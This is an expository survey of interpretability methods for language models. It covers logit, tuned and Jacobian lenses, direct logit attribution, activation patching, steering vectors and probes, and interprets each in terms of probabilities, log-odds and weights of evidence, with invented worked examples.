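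Coppola also trained an ordinary transformer with ReLU units on 18,000 small problems with known posteriors. On 2,000 new problems, its answers differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average. Coppola notes that the trained network's internal numbers need not match those in the construction. For example, Shai and colleagues mention that Rick Goldstein chose weights by hand for a transformer that perfectly predicts the process with two random bits, yet no linear map recovers the belief states from its activations.

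## Reading logits from intermediate layers and splitting them into contributions

A language model computes logits only after its last layer. But the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so an analyst can pass an intermediate state through the unembedding and get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call this method a lens. A related method divides the final logits among the parts of the network that added to the stream. A lens's scores add up to one after a softmax, and the divided logits add up like Turing's decibans, but this doesn't make them probabilities or amounts of evidence.

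### Three lenses

Let h be the residual stream at one token position after some layer, W the unembedding, and norm the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. The three best-known lenses differ only in what they do to h before applying norm and W. Each layer has its own matrices A and J and vector b.

| Lens | Output | What the output is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W norm(h)) | The next token, in an altered network whose later layers add nothing |
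| Tuned lens | softmax(W norm(Ah + b)) | The next token, as an estimate of the full network's prediction |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W norm(Jh)) | No event |

### The logit lens

The final state of the residual stream is the intermediate state h plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out those additions. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues describe this as setting them to zero. The training loss was never computed on this shortened network's outputs, so there is no reason to expect them to match frequencies.

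The lens can still be informative. *J-Space* (2026) applied it to a 34-layer Gemma model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers gave continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. They suggest two reasons. The later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the model may depend on that average as a constant. Different layers may also store the same information in different directions, while the unembedding matches only the last layer's directions.

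The logit lens also favours some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, both for the lens and for the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. The divergence between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model, measured the same way, was only 0.0068 bits.

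Because of this bias, the outputs from successive layers can't be read as a belief that is updated as evidence arrives. When a belief is updated on evidence, the posteriors must average out to the prior. In the earlier medical example, a positive test raises the probability of disease from 1 to 15 per cent and a negative test lowers it to 0.1 per cent, but the average over everyone tested is still 1 per cent. If a lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.01 at one layer and the final layer gives it an average of 0.05, the outputs break this rule, because anyone could predict the average rise before seeing the text.

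### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these problems. They keep the model fixed and choose A and b for each layer to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and the lens's output.

With this training target, a perfect tuned lens would output the expected final probability of each token, given only the activation h. The same h can lead to different final predictions, because later layers also use information from other token positions. Suppose the final probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in half of the texts with a certain h and 0.1 in the other half. By Gibbs' inequality, the best output for that h is the average, 0.5. If the model's final predictions were calibrated, a perfect lens's outputs would be too. A real tuned lens can only approximate these outputs, since it has just one matrix and one vector per layer.

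The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less token bias on models with up to 20 billion parameters. But it doesn't always make activations easier to interpret. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two lenses on image inputs, in four pairings of a language model with an image model. The tuned lens gave a higher share of interpretable readouts in one pairing, by 1.8 percentage points, and a lower share in the other three.

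The tuned lens can also skip the steps that lead to an answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so if an activation already shows what kind of answer will follow, the best prediction is the answer. This is a failure if the analyst wants to see the intermediate step.

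In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b, which applies the same correction to every input. A classifier's bias can similarly supply base rates without using the image.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, treat tuned-lens scores as showing what a model "believes" is the correct prediction. They followed the probability of the model's eventual answer through the layers of five models on multiple-choice questions. This probability rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it ended lower for wrong answers. Models also tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but mostly below 0.3.

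The similar paths make sense if the lens estimates the probability that the model will answer "B", since a misconception can become the leading answer in as early a layer as a fact can. They are a problem only for the view that the lens shows how likely "B" is to be correct.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, replaces the later layers with their average slope. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the stream at position t would change the final stream at the same position and at every later position t'. These slopes form a Jacobian matrix, and J is its average:

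J = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_t, over prompts and over positions with t' ≥ t

They averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, but ten prompts were enough for the lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate steps.

Before the rescaling, a word's score estimates how much the activation raises that word's logit, averaged over many contexts and over present and later positions. The softmax makes the scores add up to one, but they aren't probabilities of the next token or of any other single event. A slope also leaves out the logit's starting level, so a common word and a rare word have equal slopes if their logits respond equally to a change in the activation.

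*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why a slope can show intermediate steps that a fitted prediction hides. When a model processes the concept of basketball, a fitted prediction uses whatever usually follows, including the results of later computation. The slope, given by the Jacobian, estimates what the model would become more likely to say if that concept were slightly stronger. According to the review, the lens will probably still miss some concepts and report false ones.

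Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required a known intermediate word. The Jacobian lens was the best at finding that word on all six sets, but the worst at predicting the next token, where even the logit lens did better through most of the network. In the Gemma example, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens showed it.

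The Jacobian lens sometimes has only a small advantage over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that a 7-billion-parameter model suppressed. Between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens detected them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens already showed rival painters at 16 per cent of the depth, but the two lenses gave almost the same results from 64 per cent onward.

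Readouts from roughly the first third of a model are noisy. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether an average slope to the distant final layer fails to read it. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for the second possibility. The average slope equals the slope of the best linear prediction if the activations are Gaussian, but not in general. In Qwen3-8B, they estimated that the error was largest in the early layers.

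Suppose the later layers turn a single number h into h³, whose slope is 3h². If h is always 1 or -1, the average slope is 3. But the outputs are also 1 and -1, so the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1. The Jacobian lens would overstate the effect of h threefold. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, so the link with the best linear prediction may be weak in practice.

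Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the lens to look for hidden behaviours in altered models and found another kind of token bias, in which the lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A later version, the J++-lens, averages the slopes separately for eight groups of activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readouts. It worked better on differences between the models' weights.

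### Readiness to say a word

The Jacobian lens scores single tokens, whereas a belief concerns a claim, which can be true or false. A high score for "France" could come before a statement that a city is in France or that it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" was the top word at a range of layers, although the task involved no claim about oranges. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction, but less often than telling the model to think about it.

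The scores reflect something that affects the model's answers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. But *J-Space* reports that in 192 trials of one kind, such swaps produced the expected answer only 76 times at ordinary strength and 101 times at double strength.

Another experiment replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The lens had found a representation that the model uses to name the language, but not all the information the model uses to write in that language. A low score for "Spanish" would therefore be poor evidence that the network had failed to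 recognise the language.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the lens decodes "computational dispositions". A high score for a word means that the activation tends to make the model output that word when the context calls for it, much as glass tends to break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it.

### The strength of a readout

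Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens responds most strongly to certain kinds of direction in the residual stream. For a direction v of length one, the strength is a product:

|Jv| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final stream, while ρ_τ and ρ_c measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. Although ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1, none of the three factors measures probability.

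They tested this on a Bayes filter, the exact calculation an ideal observer uses to track hidden states. Each state moves around a ring, and only some tokens reveal all the states. Suppose each token has a 0.2 probability of revealing them and the latest one did, so the observer is certain of every current state. The following strengths come from their formula, with a common factor left out.

| Hidden state | Chance that the pattern continues at each step | Strength |
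|---|---|---|
| Stays in place | 0.95 | 3.01 |
| Stays in place | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| Jumps halfway around the ring | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The second state has a weaker readout than the first because the observation becomes outdated sooner. The third has the weakest because its effects at successive positions point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The observer is equally certain of all three, so readout strength can't measure certainty. In small transformers trained on such sequences, the readout strengths of the hidden states followed the predicted order in nearly every run.

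Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, a paper from November 2026, measured a different kind of strength. Their "loudness" is the logarithm of the total that the Jacobian lens gives to a set V of related words:

loudness = log Σ_{v in V} lens(v)

They applied it to the written reasoning of two language models navigating a grid. They also trained probes on activations pooled from many positions to predict, from a single activation, whether the model would move up, down, left or right. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained at random positions was 75 per cent accurate where direction words were loudest and 66 per cent accurate at random positions. Guessing would be 25 per cent accurate. The pattern persisted when they excluded written direction words and the tokens near them. The loudness of words about the grid's layout had no such relationship with accuracy.

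The lens was a poor predictor of which direction the model would choose. When Dimofte and colleagues used its highest-scoring direction as the prediction, accuracy at the loudest layer was 26.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2 per cent for the other model. Loudness adds up the scores for all directions, so it doesn't show how they differ. If the scores for the direction words total 0.2, the loudness is -1.61 nats whether "left" has nearly all of that total or an equal share. Loudness is evidence about where a probe is likely to work, but the study covered only one environment and one kind of information, which the probes could decode well.

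### Splitting a logit difference into contributions

The final residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Let u_c be the vector that part c adds, and let s be the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Let w_A and w_B be the unembedding vectors of two tokens, with the normalisation's fixed weights included. The difference between the tokens' logits is then

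z_A - z_B = Σ_c (w_A - w_B) · u_c / s

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. Each part can be a whole layer or something as small as a single neuron. A neuron's contribution is its activation times a number that depends only on the weights and s.

The table gives an invented example in which a model compares "Paris" with "Rome". The last column assumes that the final scale s is 4 instead of 2.

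| Part | Before dividing by s | Contribution if s = 2 | Contribution if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attention head 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Attention head 2 | -3 | -1.5 | -0.75 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With only these two tokens to choose from, "Paris" has a probability of 0.982 when s is 2 and 0.881 when it is 4. The scale depends on the whole stream, so every part affects the size of every other part's contribution. The sum is exact for the scale the model used, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one of the parts were removed.

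The method also credits only components that contribute directly to the tokens' logits. An early head that identifies the spider may add nothing directly to the logit of "eight", while a later neuron that responds to "spider" and raises that logit gets all the credit. The ant experiment shows that the earlier step can still determine the answer.

### Whether each contribution is evidence

A contribution is a weight of evidence for "Paris" over "Rome" only if it passes Turing's check: the average of exp(contribution) must be 1 over texts in which "Rome" comes next. A part that adds 3 nats to "Paris" on every text fails, because its average is about 20. Like a prior, it raises the log-odds without distinguishing between the texts.

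Contributions that each pass this test may still not add correctly. Turing's clues had to be conditionally independent to be added, but the parts of a transformer process the same text and use one another's outputs. Two heads may copy "Paris" from the same earlier sentence, which counts that sentence twice unless training has made their contributions smaller.

Another difficulty is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when one part is removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that removing one attention layer caused another to do this. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families when they removed single attention heads, though the repair was incomplete and varied between prompts. One cause was a change in the final scale s.

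In the table's example, removing head 1 should lower the log-odds by 3 nats, from 4 to 1. But if removing it also changed head 2's contribution from -1.5 to -0.5, the log-odds would fall only to 2. The measured effect of removing head 1 would then be 2 nats, although its contribution was 3.

Correlated evidence can produce a similar gap without any reasoning error. The two letter sensors discussed earlier, one of which copied the other 90 per cent of the time, had weights of 1.52 nats each and gave 3.04 nats when they agreed. If the system detects that one has failed, the correct weight for the other rises to 2.94 nats. The total then falls by only 0.10 nats, although the missing sensor had contributed 1.52. Self-repair therefore shows that a part's contribution is not the same as the amount of evidence lost when that part is removed. The total can still be a good estimate of the log-odds.

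*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of neuron that change the model's confidence without favouring any particular token. One kind, entropy neurons, writes mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores, so their direct contribution to the logits is close to zero. But they make the residual stream larger, and the final normalisation then scales down all the logits, as a higher temperature would, by an amount that depends on the input. In the table, such a neuron could raise s from 2 to 4 and remove 2 nats from the total while its own contribution was 0.

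Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the tokens' base rates, so the neurons' contributions resemble an adjustment to the prior more than evidence from the text.

### Circuits that work in parallel

Contributions can still be amounts of evidence if separate circuits (groups of parts that work together) use independent information. For example, two calibrated forecasters might have information that is conditionally independent given the outcome. If the prior odds are even and each forecaster gives odds of 2 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 1. Ten such forecasters would give 1,024 to 1. A network classifying an animal could do the same by adding the logits that one circuit computes from the ears to those that another computes from the nose.

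Adding posterior log-odds gives the correct result only when the prior is even. A positive result on either of the two medical tests described earlier gives posterior log-odds of -1.71. Adding the two posteriors gives -3.42, a probability of 3 per cent instead of the correct 77 per cent, because the sum includes the 1 per cent base rate twice. The circuits in a network must therefore supply only evidence, and the prior must be added once.

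If this picture is also right about learning, each circuit a network adds should multiply the odds of the correct answer and so lower the loss. If each circuit gives odds of 100 to 1, two give 10,000 to 1 and three give 1,000,000 to 1. The third circuit lowers the loss from about 0.0001 to 0.000001 nats, and removing it multiplies the loss by about 100. If a network instead handled each type of case with a separate circuit, removing one would affect only the cases that relied on it.

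Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, are the clearest example. They learn several circuits, each based on a different frequency, and add the circuits' logits. The argument is a simplified model rather than a theorem about all networks, and it fails when circuits share information or respond to one another. If the circuits are parallel, removing one should lower the log-odds by that circuit's contribution and leave the other contributions unchanged. Self-repair suggests that the parts are not parallel in this sense.

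### Effects in logits and in probabilities

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one part's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. The result depends on whether the researcher measures the logit difference or the probability. With two possible tokens, adding 2 nats to the logit difference always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but how much the probability changes depends on its starting value.

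| Log-odds before and after | Probability before and after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| -4 to -2 | 0.018 to 0.119 | 0.101 |
| -2 to 0 | 0.119 to 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.500 to 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.881 to 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 |

If five parts each add 2 nats to the logit difference, a researcher who restores them one after another and measures probability will give the most credit to whichever two she restores second and third. If she measured the logit difference instead, she would credit all five equally.

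Measuring effects in probability can also hide parts that work against the correct answer. At log-odds of -4, a part that adds 2 nats raises the probability by 0.101, while one that subtracts 2 nats lowers it by only 0.016, because the probability is already close to zero and can't fall below it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of measure could change which parts seemed important, and that probability could miss parts with a negative effect. The paper generally recommends the logit difference.

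The logit difference, however, ignores every token except the two being compared. If patching lowers the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.006 and 0.003, their logit difference stays at 0.69 nats even though the model will now almost certainly output a different token. The logit difference is therefore better for comparing how much parts of the model contribute to a choice between two tokens, while the probability shows how much the patch changes what the model is likely to output.

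## Steering and in-context examples as shifts in log-odds

To steer a model, a researcher adds a chosen vector to its activations while it processes a prompt. A common way to get the vector is to run the model on two sets of texts, for example cheerful and gloomy ones, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract one average from the other. If v is the activation and d is this vector, steering with strength m replaces v with v + md.

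Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. In some experiments, steering and examples together shift the log-odds of a behaviour by the sum of their separate shifts.

### Why a direction can act on log-odds

Suppose a logistic classifier can read from v whether a text is cheerful. Its log-odds are w·v + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. After steering they are

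w·(v + md) + b = (w·v + b) + m(w·d)

Steering therefore changes the log-odds by m(w·d), whatever v was. If w·d is 2, a strength of 1 adds 2 nats.

This arithmetic describes the analyst's classifier, and the model's outputs need not change to match. At the last layer, however, the unembedding acts as the classifier. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider the log-odds of "queen" over "king" when the next token must be one of the two. These log-odds equal the dot product of the final activation and the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. If the differences for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man" and all similar pairs point the same way, one direction controls the log-odds for every pair. Park and colleagues prove that adding a suitable vector then raises the odds of the female word in each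 pair, without changing the odds for concepts that can vary independently, such as language.

For example, let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (0, 3) for the French "roi" and (2, 3) for "reine". Adding (1, 0) to the final activation adds 2 nats to the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "reine" over "roi". It does not change the log-odds of "roi" over "king".

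### Why training might produce such directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations. In the paper's simplified model of language, each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female.

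The first explanation assumes that the model's log-odds for an open concept always equal that concept's overall log-odds, k. Let f be the vector for a context that leaves the concept open, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between unembedding vectors for two pairs of words. Then f·Δ₁ and f·Δ₂ both equal k, so

f·(Δ₁ - Δ₂) = 0

Because this holds for every such context, the two differences must be identical except in directions outside the space these contexts span, so they are parallel within that space.

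A perfectly trained model would meet the condition if the concepts were independent. The condition often fails in real text. For example, "The nurse said that" and "The ruler said that" don't specify the person's sex, but they affect how likely "she" is. The condition also covers only contexts that provide no evidence about the concept, so it doesn't explain how evidence changes an activation.

The second explanation concerns contexts that settle the concept. In these contexts the wrong word should have a probability near zero, and the closer it gets to zero, the larger the logit difference must be. Gradient descent keeps increasing the logit difference and turns the vector difference within each pair towards one direction, as in the classifiers that Soudry and colleagues studied. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that the vector differences for one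 concept all end up parallel. In their simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between these differences was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In the language model LLaMA-2 the differences for one concept were only partly aligned, so a single concept direction is an approximation for that model.

### One formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested steering and in-context examples together in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026, first released in November 2025). They used sets of 1,000 questions, each set based on a persona, which is a group of traits or opinions such as the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest.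 The prompts contained up to 128 questions with answers that fit the persona, followed by a new question.

Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1-α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering or examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how the effect of the examples grows with N.

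Without steering, this is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, with b as the prior and γN^(1-α) as the evidence. If the examples were conditionally independent and equally informative, they would contribute γN. Earlier studies found that language models gain less than this from long prompts, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply γN by N^(-α), an empirical correction that Bayes' rule does not require.

The following table uses made-up values of a = 1, b = -6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5.

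| Examples | Log-odds, m = 0 | Probability, m = 0 | Log-odds, m = 1 | Probability, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -6 | 0.002 | -5 | 0.007 |
| 4 | -3 | 0.047 | -2 | 0.119 |
| 9 | -1.5 | 0.182 | -0.5 | 0.378 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.953 | 4 | 0.982 |

Steering always adds 1 nat, but it raises the probability by 0.004 with no examples and by 0.231 with 16. The behaviour can therefore seem to appear suddenly although the log-odds change smoothly. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, where the two answers are equally likely:

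N* = [-(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1-α))

Without steering, N* is (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. At m = 1 it is (5/1.5)², or about 11.

### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five personas that those models rarely adopt by default. For each persona and model, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the missing results from the rest.

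For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also worked on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama (0.98), which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. It worked less well on personas that the smaller Llama already tended to adopt (0.87).

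The crossover results are a more demanding test than the correlation, because many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and a curve with roughly the right shape will correlate well with them. Both results together are good evidence that the two effects add on the log-odds scale over the tested range. They are weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, because any other process that adds the same terms would fit equally well.

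The fit also describes averages over 100 prompts rather than single prompts. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of -4 and the other half have log-odds of 4, so the average probability is 0.5. If steering adds 2 nats to every prompt, the average probability rises only to 0.56, which has log-odds of 0.23. The fitted value of a could therefore be much smaller than the shift in each prompt's log-odds.

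For Llama-3.1-8B, the relation held for strengths between -3 and 3 on three personas and between -1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond some strength, the probability moved back towards 0.5, even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the persona non-linearly or not at all, or that the method of constructing the vector failed.

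The last possibility is plausible, because averaging activation differences works badly when they point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between these directions helps predict whether steering will succeed on a dataset.

### What happens as steering gets stronger

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effect of steering in a simplified network that has learned its training probabilities perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after texts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting texts. Steering with strength m changes the probability of z after context x to

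p_m(z | x) = p(z | x) exp(m·M(z)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the result of reinforcement learning with a penalty, with M(z) in place of the reward. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) a log-odds, but it compares the probability of one token after two kinds of text. It is therefore closer to the weight of evidence that seeing the token would provide about which kind of text came before it.

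Suppose a model is steered towards joy, and M is 1 for "glad", 2 for "ecstatic" and 0 for "table". The table shows how steering would change some invented starting probabilities.

| Strength | "glad" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.409 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.824 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

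The total probability of the joyful words keeps rising, but the probability of "glad" rises and then falls as "ecstatic" takes a larger share. The concept's log-odds do not rise linearly here because the two joyful words have different values of M. With only two possible answers, the theory predicts that the log-odds change linearly, by exactly m[M("Yes") - M("No")].

That result can't by itself explain the persona experiments, because a constant push towards "Yes" would make the persona's answer more likely on half the questions and less likely on the other half. The layers after the steered one must combine the added vector with the question to produce the answer that fits the persona, and the simplified network leaves out this step.

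The theory also seems to contradict the claim by Park and colleagues that steering leaves other concepts unchanged. The claims differ partly because the two papers measure different events. If "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" start at 0.25 each, the earlier steering vector lowers "king" and "roi" to 0.06 each. The odds between those two words stay even, and French words still have half the total probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into separate concepts, so raising the probability of one concept must lower the total probability of the others.

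In the simplified network, any steering that changes the probabilities raises the average cross-entropy, because the unsteered probabilities already minimize it. For a small steering strength m, the increase is about m²/2 times the average variance of M(z).

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of many tokens rose and then fell. Cross-entropy was lowest near zero strength. The probability of the concept mostly followed a sigmoid, with exceptions especially when they steered early layers. In one case, the probability appeared to rise, dip and rise again, partly because the model that judged the texts classified words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressing evil.

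For real transformers, they also proved that the output stops depending on the prompt as the steering strength grows without limit. The added vector becomes so large that the rescaling before the unembedding shrinks everything else toward zero. This could explain why the persona results moved back to 0.5, since a model that ignores the question will match the persona on half the questions on average.

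Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fitted a formula to the whole range of strengths:

log-odds = (k·m + c) × D(m) + b

Here k is the effect of steering, c comes from the prompt, and D(m) is a factor that falls as steering moves the activation away from its usual region. While D(m) is close to 1, the log-odds change linearly with steering strength. At higher strengths, the effects of both the prompt and the steering fade. The formula explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in most tests on two models. But D(m) has separate parameters for positive and negative strengths, which brings the formula to nine adjustable numbers. With that many, a close fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

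Xu and colleagues also track "utility", their measure of whether the model can still give a coherent, relevant answer. They calculate it from the total probability of two fixed answers, so it can fall even when the model just switches to another good wording.

### A changed prior or added evidence

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the model's prior, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input. A new base rate has this effect, as in the tumour example, but so does a piece of evidence with a fixed weight that is conditionally independent of the other evidence.

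In the made-up example, steering at m = 1 could mean either that the prior log-odds have risen from -6 to -5, or that the prior is still -6 and the model has received 1 nat of evidence. Both descriptions predict the same output for every number of examples, so behaviour alone can't show which is right.

Behaviour can rule out some versions of the evidence reading, such as the one in which steering is equivalent to adding a fixed number of examples. Under the fitted formula, one nat of steering has the same effect as adding less than half an example when the prompt has none, but almost six when it already has 16. A different kind of evidence, such as an instruction to adopt the persona, might still add the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the prompt has.

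Turing's check favours reading steering as a change in the prior when we consider all the prompts together. Steering at m = 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72 in every case, so the average factor for a false hypothesis is 2.72, whereas real evidence would average 1. The vector therefore provides no evidence about any particular prompt. The network might still process it as evidence, especially since researchers build the vector from activations on texts that express the persona.

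To decide between these possibilities, we need to look at how later layers use the changed activation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first did this for a task with known rules. They trained a model to write down the state of a system after each move, then changed its internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. Random changes to the same number of dimensions had this effect in only about 2 per cent of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

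They then tested steering on two language tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and translating English words into Spanish. They built the vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with correct examples. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the median change that correct examples make to the activation. Vectors about as large as that change had little effect, though they should work if steering reproduces what correct examples do to the activation. Copying the activation produced by correct examples into the chosen layer alone gave less than 2 per cent of the improvement from copying it into that layer and all the later ones.

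In these two cases, steering did not work by recreating the activation that correct examples produce at that layer. This counts against the simplest version of the evidence reading, but it doesn't establish that steering changed a prior. Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering was especially effective, and they used a different kind of vector from the persona experiments. A similar test for personas would need a known rule for how later layers should use a prior. For the written states, the rules of the moves provided such a rule.

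## What a probe's probability describes

To train a probe, an analyst runs a network on many inputs, records and labels the activations, and fits a classifier to predict the labels from them. The probability that the classifier outputs is therefore the probe's, not the network's.

### How a logistic probe works

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. They ran each model on 100 problems and recorded the activation a at the last token of each solution. The label y was 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The probe is a logistic regression:

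P(y = 1 | a) = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Training leaves the language model fixed and adjusts only w and b. With p for the probe's output, it minimises

average of [-y log p - (1-y) log(1-p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, as weight decay does.

Without the penalty, the argument about the blurry photo applies, so the best output for an activation is the share of training cases with that activation that carry the label. For the probe's probability, the event is therefore the analyst's label, the information is the activation, and the cases are the ones the analyst collected. The probe may not output the correct share, because it can only apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the activation's values.

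Similarly, a doctor who reads 39 °C on a thermometer assigns flu a higher probability during an epidemic than at other times. Both probabilities are the doctor's inferences from the same reading.

A probe's output can change while the network stays the same. Suppose an analyst reduces each activation to a single number. Its mean is 1 for right answers and -1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The table shows the probability of a right answer that each of five probes would return when this number is 0.5.

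| Training cases | Weight | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the answers right | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 80 per cent right | 2 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 20 per cent right | 2 | -1.39 | 0.40 |
| Half right, with a penalty of about w²/16 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Half right, but wrong answers centred on 0 | 1 | -0.5 | 0.50 |

The base-rate correction described earlier can convert between the first three rows. The penalty pulls every output towards the base rate. In the last row the analyst chose problems on which wrong answers look more like right ones, so the same activation is weaker evidence.

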